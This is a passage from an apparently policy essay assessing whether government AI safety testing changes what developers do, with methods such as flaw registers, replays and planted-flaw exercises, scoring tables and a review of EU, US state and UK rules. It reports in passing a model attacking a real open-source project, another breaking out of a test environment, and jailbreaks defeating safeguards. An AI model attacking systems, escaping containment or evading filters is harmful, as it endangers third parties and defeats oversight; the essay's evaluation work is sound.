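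A better example is the letter in which UK AISI's directors briefed the prime minister on the growing risks. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

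The letter was one of several influences. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Burnham had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and that a cyber-attack, apparently with help from AI, had just hit the work and pensions ministry. The Budget had also put £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protection for schools and hospitals, but no public information links that money to a particular test.

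### Working out what caused what

The easiest improvement would be a register with five dates for each flaw: when the developer first knew of it, when the testers reported it, when the developer planned a fix, when the fix went live, and when someone rechecked it. If the developer planned the fix before the testers reported the flaw, the testers didn't cause the fix, though they may have sped it up. A neutral party could hold sealed copies to prevent backdating. The register would show whether Anthropic already intended to redesign its classifiers in 2025, and whether OpenAI's monitor for Astra came before or after the British findings.

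Dates still can't show what would have happened without the test. Comparing tested releases with untested ones can mislead, because developers and governments don't choose models for testing at random. Suppose governments test the ten most capable models of a year and skip ten weaker ones, and serious incidents follow four of the tested releases and two of the untested ones. Testing would appear to double the danger, even if incidents would have followed eight of the stronger releases without it. If companies instead withhold from testing the models they expect to do badly, the comparison can make testing look more effective than it is.

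A useful comparison needs models that missed a test for reasons unrelated to their safety. The White House request of September 2026 nearly provides one, since it was partly politically motivated. But it affected very few models, neither company has confirmed the full list, and Mythos 5.1 went only to selected American organisations, so its record can't be compared with that of a product on general sale.

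Testers could create a better comparison themselves. If they have time to examine only some of a group of similar models in depth, they could choose which ones at random. They could also choose at random which minor flaws to report immediately and which to report a month later, then count how many of the delayed ones the developer had already fixed without being told. Holding back a serious flaw for an experiment would be irresponsible.

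Replaying a test can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the situation. In October, UK AISI and Anthropic published reviews of the July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Since they all started from the same point, the gap probably reflects a difference between the models. Testers could likewise replay their old attacks on a repaired product to measure how much it had improved, though they would still need the dates to know who had prompted the repair.

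### Planting flaws for testers to find

A developer, or preferably an independent body, could put known flaws into a copy of a model and its safeguards, seal the list, and let the testers work as usual to see how many they catch. Airports check their screeners in a similar way, by sending staff through security with fake weapons. The planted flaws might include a phrase that switches off a filter, or a wrong setting that leaves some content unchecked.

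Ten planted flaws are too few to measure precisely what share of flaws the testers catch. If they find 6 of the 10, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% interval, calculated as for Mythos Preview's attempts on the cyber range, runs from 26% to 88%. A team that normally catches 80% of flaws would find six or fewer about 12% of the time, and one that normally catches only 40% would find six or more about 17% of the time. Finding 30 of 50 would narrow the interval to about 45% to 74%. Fifty is a lot for one test, but the institutes could spread them over several.

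The result also gives a rough idea of how many real flaws remain. If the same testers found nine genuine flaws, and genuine flaws are as hard to find as planted ones, then:

estimated total = 9 / 0.6 = 15

Six flaws would still be in the product. At the ends of the interval, the total would be 9 / 0.88 ≈ 10 or 9 / 0.26 ≈ 35, so anything from one to 26 could remain. The true range is wider, because this calculation leaves out the luck involved in finding the nine. Planted flaws are probably easier to find than real ones, because somebody has to think of them first, so six is probably too low.

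If two governments searched for the same ten flaws, they would also learn how much each team's testing adds to the other's. If each team finds six and they find eight between them, both missed the same two. The correlation between their misses is then (0.2 − 0.16) / 0.24 ≈ 0.17, so the misses are close to independent. If both find the same six, the correlation is 1 and the second team added nothing. Ten flaws can give only a crude estimate of this correlation, but the published results of joint tests don't provide any estimate of it.

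The method measures whether testers notice flaws, but not whether a developer acts on them. Testers who know about the exercise may look for the planted flaws and neglect the rest of the model.

### How the cases score

In the tables, "unknown" means that the evidence may exist where outsiders can't see it.

| Case | Changes before release | Delay or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Unknown: neither company reported a response | Not met: no sign of either |
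| Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Partly met: OpenAI patched seven attacks in time but not the one on GPT-5, and Anthropic gave no dates | Not met: OpenAI released GPT-5 while still working on a patch |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Unknown: neither side reported any | Not met: Anthropic credited its own tests |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Partly met: no visible change at launch, but a better classifier before the model came back | Partly met: testers prolonged a suspension that followed Amazon's warning |
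| Kimi K3, 2026 | Unknown: Moonshot reported none | Not met: Moonshot published the weights anyway |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Unknown: the new monitor may be older than the British findings | Not met: OpenAI attributed its restrictions to other evidence |

The second table covers what happened outside the developer.

| Case | Later events | Unwelcome results | Use by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Unknown: no published retest of the safeguards | Met: the institutes reported that jailbreaks beat the new Sonnet | Unknown: no use on record |
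| Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Unknown: no real attack on record | Partly met: the companies admitted flaws but gave few numbers | Unknown: no use on record |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Partly met: UK AISI warned against relying on one failure, and a newer version soon succeeded | Unknown: the results suited Anthropic | Partly met: UK AISI advised defenders, but nobody knows how many listened |
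| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Partly met: UK AISI got close to a broad jailbreak, and Amazon soon reported a narrow one | Not met: neither government published its own account | Partly met: officials used CAISI's tests before restoring the model |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Partly met: a security firm later reported that the model broke out of a test environment | Partly met: bad news for Moonshot, but welcome in Washington | Unknown: no use on record |
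| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Partly met: OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 for similar behaviour | Met: UK AISI published the unrequested attacks | Met: the NCSC based a warning on the December test |

The other three criteria apply to the whole programme. The criterion requiring a decision rule is **not met** in any of the cases. OpenAI's Critical level came closest to meeting it, but nobody had said which British test result would change Astra's launch.

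The criterion on the share of releases tested is **partly met** for Britain. It tested at least five of the ten major releases of 2026 before they came out, and possibly as many as eight, as some cases are unclear. Whether the United States meets the criterion is **unknown**, because the centre has published so little.

The criterion that access survives disagreement is also **partly met**. UK AISI published its finding about Astra during the dispute with Washington and later received GPT-6.2 Astra. It was also publishing with Anthropic in October about Mythos 5's misbehaviour, which suggests the two were still on good terms. But LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that a British minister had to lobby to get the American request reversed, and nobody has confirmed that UK AISI received Mythos 5.1.

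The scores are lowest on the criteria that would have required a developer to give up the most. Fixing a flaw takes some engineers' time and publishing a criticism slightly hurts the company's reputation, but a delay can make the company lose its lead. Only Fable 5 scores anything for delay or restriction, and in that case the government had the power to keep the model off the market.

### What legal force would change

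The European Union has gone furthest in giving testers such power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and demand access that can include source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

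These powers let the Commission investigate, but developers don't need its approval before each release. The AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's documents aren't enough to establish compliance, or when the office suspects a systemic risk. Developers can show compliance by signing the EU's code of practice, which requires them to give the office a safety policy that meets set criteria. The powers also apply to models offered in Europe, so they presumably wouldn't have applied to Mythos 5.1.

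Illinois has chosen an audit law. An auditor mainly checks whether a company did what it said it would do, and can hardly find a breach of a promise to "consider" a pause. California's law SB 53 has the same weakness. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies, including for models they use internally, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The stock market valued Anthropic at around $1.3 trillion in late November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so a fine of that size would be negligible for the company.

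Audits could help show whether the testing caused a change. An auditor with access to internal messages could establish when a company first knew about a flaw, which no outside tester has been able to do reliably.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press reports that Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing" and that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies. The accord may have had some effect anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI presented its November agreements with outside evaluators as part of its commitments.

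Amodei, who signed the agreement for Anthropic, wants to go considerably further, with mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and regulators who could block internal use as well as commercial release. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill to ban superintelligent AI, replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Sacks would presumably answer that a start-up, unlike Anthropic, can't afford the paperwork.

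A well-written law could fix several of the failures in the cases. It could guarantee testers a minimum amount of time, which would have helped with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and require a check of the final version, which GPT-5.5 never had. It could require the government to publish a summary of every test. It could also cover models that companies have not released, such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Britain plans to require reports of serious AI incidents and near misses, which would make it much easier to compare test findings with later events.

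No British law can compel the US government to let a model leave the US. Governments also use their powers erratically when they have no rule for deciding when to act, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed.

A law can't make the tests more informative either. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way. If a regulator had to pass or fail models on evidence of this quality, a company could truthfully advertise that the government had approved its product, which would strengthen the complaint about borrowed credibility. Belfield's release gate reduces this danger by letting the regulator demand more tests, more safeguards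 or further training when the evidence doesn't show that a model is acceptably safe, though the regulator would still have to define "acceptably".
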